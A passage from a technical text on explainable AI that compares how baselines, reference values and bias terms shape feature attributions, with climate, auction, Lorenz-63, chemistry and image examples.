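Merrick and Taly warn about this cancellation. They recommend asking a contrastive question, choosing references that suit it, and calculating the attributions for each reference separately before summarising them. The mean is only one possible summary, and here it would be better to report the winter and summer comparisons side by side.

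### Choosing the baseline to fit the question

In regression, users can choose a baseline whose score is relevant to their question. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue in *Carefully choose the baseline* that attribution is ill-defined, even for a linear model, until someone specifies a baseline, and that the freedom to choose one is useful.

They worked with 80 runs of a climate simulation covering 1850 to 2100. Each run has the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but different natural fluctuations. They trained a small network to take one year's 10,512-pixel temperature map from a single run and predict that year's global temperature averaged over all the runs. The network therefore had to separate the lasting warming from passing fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error was about 0.07 °C.

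The network predicted 15.4 °C for one run's map of 2022. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four baselines, the last three of which came from the same run.

| Baseline | Baseline score (°C) | Sum of attributions (°C) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel at 0 °C | about 0 | 15.4 | Why isn't the planet at freezing point? |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Why is 2022 warmer than the 19th century? |
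| The year 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of this century? |

The network's prediction for the zero map is near zero, so attributions computed with this baseline add up to almost the whole output. They fall mainly between 55° south and 55° north. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing, which is correct but already well known to climate scientists. The zero map also doesn't occur in the data, and it gives no attribution to a pixel at exactly 0 °C, a result that depends on the Celsius scale.

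With the 19th-century baseline, the attributions leave out 92% of the output but are more informative about warming. The largest attributions were over the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific. The far north contributed little, although it warmed a lot. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. With 2025 as the baseline, the attributions didn't highlight that year's strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, which is consistent with the network having learned not to use it.

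IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline and very different maps when the baselines differed. Two methods compared with different baselines could therefore disagree only because of the baselines.

They add that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already define the comparison. But each of the three questions about the tumour scan needed its own baseline, which suggests that a single one is not enough.

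Letzgus and colleagues approach the choice from the output. They ask the user to name a reference value $\tilde{y}$ and then explain

$$g(x) = F(x) - \tilde{y}$$

In their example, one person bids 1,100 at an auction, another bids 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. They say that with a reference of 0, the bidders share the credit roughly equally. If the seller values the item at 1,000, the question becomes why it sold for 100 more, and only the higher bidder gets credit.

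Choosing a reference value doesn't determine a single baseline input, because many pairs of bids give a price of 1,000. The table shows Baseline Shapley attributions for three baselines.

| Baseline bids | Price at the baseline | Attribution of the 1,100 bid | Attribution of the 900 bid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | −50 | 100 |

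The rough equality in the first row also depends on the method. On the straight path from a baseline where both bids are 0, the larger bid is higher at every point after the start, so IG attributes all 1,100 to it.

Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one such baseline can bias the explanation, and they suggest averaging over several. They also suggest keeping the old baseline and explaining the clipped output $\max(0, F(x) - \tilde{y})$ instead. In the auction, the clipped output is 0 when both bids are 0 and 100 for the actual bids, so the attributions sum to 100, all of it assigned to the higher bidder. For the weather model, with a reference of 24 °C and a baseline prediction of 0 °C, clipping makes the gradient zero until the forecast passes 24 °C, so only the last part of the path contributes to the attributions. The reference value must lie between the old baseline's prediction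 and the prediction being explained. Clipping can also introduce some bias, though Letzgus and colleagues expect it to be smaller.

Some methods take no baseline input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Letzgus and colleagues adapt it to a reference value either by retraining a copy of the network to predict $g$ or by rewriting the last layers so they compute $g$ exactly. On five small datasets, they compared the results with Shapley values for the clipped output. Compared with rescaling the original attributions, rewriting reduced the error by 22% and retraining reduced it by 17%.

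They also applied the rewriting method to a network that estimates age from a photograph. For a 96-year-old, almost the whole face contributed when the reference was 10 years. A closer reference removes the obvious part of the explanation and leaves the detail, so when the reference was 80 years, mainly the area around the eyes contributed.

The drawback of the retraining method is that its attributions explain a different model from the original. In a chemistry example, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms. With a reference of zero, the attributions assigned most of the energy to the atoms, and it was hard to tell strong bonds from weak ones. They then retrained the network with a reference based on the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds. The new attributions highlighted double bonds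 and rings, as a chemist would expect. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a test molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46.

### Averages that never occur

Average states are popular baselines in the earth sciences, where they often represent normal conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, published in August 2026, warns that an average state may be one that the system never reaches, especially when there are many variables. It tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

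$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state $(x, y, z)$ moves around a butterfly-shaped set called the attractor and switches unpredictably between its two wings. A neural network learned to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. The all-zero state is not on the attractor, so a zero baseline compares each forecast with the forecast from a state the system never reaches.

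The average state has the same fault. Reversing the signs of both $x$ and $y$ leaves the equations unchanged, so both variables average zero in the long run. But if both are zero, their rates of change are also zero, and they stay at zero forever while $z$ shrinks. A system that keeps switching between the wings can therefore never have been in that state.

The correct forecast from the average state is exactly zero for $x$ and $y$, and about half the starting value for $z$. A network that had learned this would predict near-zero values for $x$ and $y$ from the average state, so the near-zero check wouldn't reveal that the state is impossible.

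Gradient times input and most versions of LRP have an implied baseline of zero, while IG and SHAP used the average state. For each of these two families, the study also calculates a physical counterpart directly from the equations. The sizes of the attributions correlated strongly with their own family's counterpart (0.86 to 0.99) and weakly with the other family's (0.19 to 0.33). The families also differ in whether they average gradients along a path, so the difference in correlation isn't purely an effect of the baseline.

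The study suggests replacing a fixed average with the average for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same simulation, depending on the question. It recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution. In regression, the baseline's score should be reported too, because the sum of the attributions depends on it.

### Training the model on the baseline

If the baseline's score is unsuitable, one can train the model to change it. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, did this with networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. They wanted a neutral prediction for their baseline, a blank molecule with every feature of its atoms and atom pairs set to zero.

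They filled each training batch of 99 examples with 33 real molecules, 33 blank molecules labelled 1 (binds) and 33 blank molecules labelled 0 (doesn't bind). The network can't satisfy both labels for identical inputs. If it gives the blank molecule a probability $p$, the usual classification loss for blanks is on average

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. The blank molecule duly received a prediction of 0.5.

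This prediction is neutral but not near zero, so the attributions sum to 0.47 for a molecule with a score of 0.97 and to −0.48 for one with a score of 0.02. McCloskey and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is far from the predictions for both molecules that bind and those that don't. Labelling every blank 0 should instead push the baseline's score towards zero. That would suit explanations of why a molecule binds, but not of why one fails to bind.

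The attributions helped the researchers find mistakes in the networks. They had labelled the molecules by their own rules, one of which required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. One molecule that met this rule scored 0.97, but some of the attribution fell on atoms irrelevant to the rule. When they altered the molecule around those atoms, the score fell to 0.20, although the new molecule still met the rule. They don't compare these attributions with ones from an ordinarily trained network, so it's unclear how much the neutral baseline helped.

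Training on the baseline changes the model being explained. Two thirds of each batch consisted of blank molecules, and in a later experiment on a real protein target it was half. The networks still classified new molecules almost perfectly, but the labels followed simple rules without any noise. The method is no use for explaining a model that is already in service, unless its owner is willing to replace it. (Removing the bias terms has the same drawback.)

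The extra examples also control the score only at the blank molecule. A network could learn to return 0.5 for that one input as a special case, and quite different scores a short distance along the path. The attributions would then include the jump from the special case to normal behaviour, which a plot of the score along the path would reveal.

### Giving the biases part of the credit

All the methods so far divide a difference between two outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide the whole output of a ReLU network without choosing a baseline, by giving some of the credit to the bias terms:

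$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}$$

Here the $b_j$ are all the biases in the network. The proof treats the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying the inputs and the biases of a ReLU network by the same positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$. Differentiating both sides of $F(kx; kb) = k\,F(x; b)$ with respect to $k$ and setting $k$ to 1 gives the formula.

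For a linear weather model whose inputs all average zero, the inputs would contribute 7 degrees and the bias 24. Stating the baseline score gives the same numbers, because the model's output is its bias when every input is at its average.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that two desirable properties, a broad form of completeness and weak dependence on the input, cannot both hold for a map over the inputs alone. This form of completeness requires that one can recover the output from the map and the input. Weak dependence requires the map to be the same throughout each region in which a ReLU network is linear.

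The argument is by counting. In one region, a network with $n$ inputs computes $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$, which has $n + 1$ adjustable numbers. If a map is constant within the region and the output at every point can be recovered from it, the map must encode all $n + 1 $ numbers, but it has only $n$ entries. (This assumes that the map changes continuously with the weights. Otherwise, the digits of a single entry could encode two numbers.) A second version of their definition covers completeness with a baseline, so the result applies to IG.

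One example of the conflict is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At the baseline, $(0,0)$, the function is exactly zero.

| Input | Output | IG attribution of $x_1$ | IG attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$, yet the ranking reverses as the input moves away from zero. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The reversal is also defensible, because $x_2$ had the larger effect along the first part of each path, and IG accounts for the whole change from $(0,0)$.

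Crediting the biases can leave the input features with no credit, as in the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, the constant 1 at the front gets the entire output, while IG with a zero baseline gives it all to $x$. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this result to avoid depending on a baseline, but it doesn't tell a user which features mattered.

The credit also depends on how the network represents the function. One can write the same $f$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. At $x = 2$ the biases still get a total of 1, but all of it now goes to the −1 inside the last unit. The formula's result also depends on which pixel brightness is coded as zero, since shifting the code moves credit between the input and the bias.

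In large networks, the biases can account for a substantial share of the attribution. Srinivas and Fleuret count the constants in batch normalisation layers as biases and observe that these are often much larger than ordinary biases. The full decomposition contains a number for every bias at every position in the network, which is too many to read.

For image networks, they condense these numbers into a single heatmap called FullGrad. To compute it, they take the absolute values of the input term and of each bias map, rescale them to between 0 and 1, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them up. They report that FullGrad outperformed existing methods in tests that removed pixels, both with and without retraining the network. Those tests evaluate how the heatmap ranks pixels. Because of the absolute values and the rescaling, the heatmap's values no longer add up to $F(x)$.
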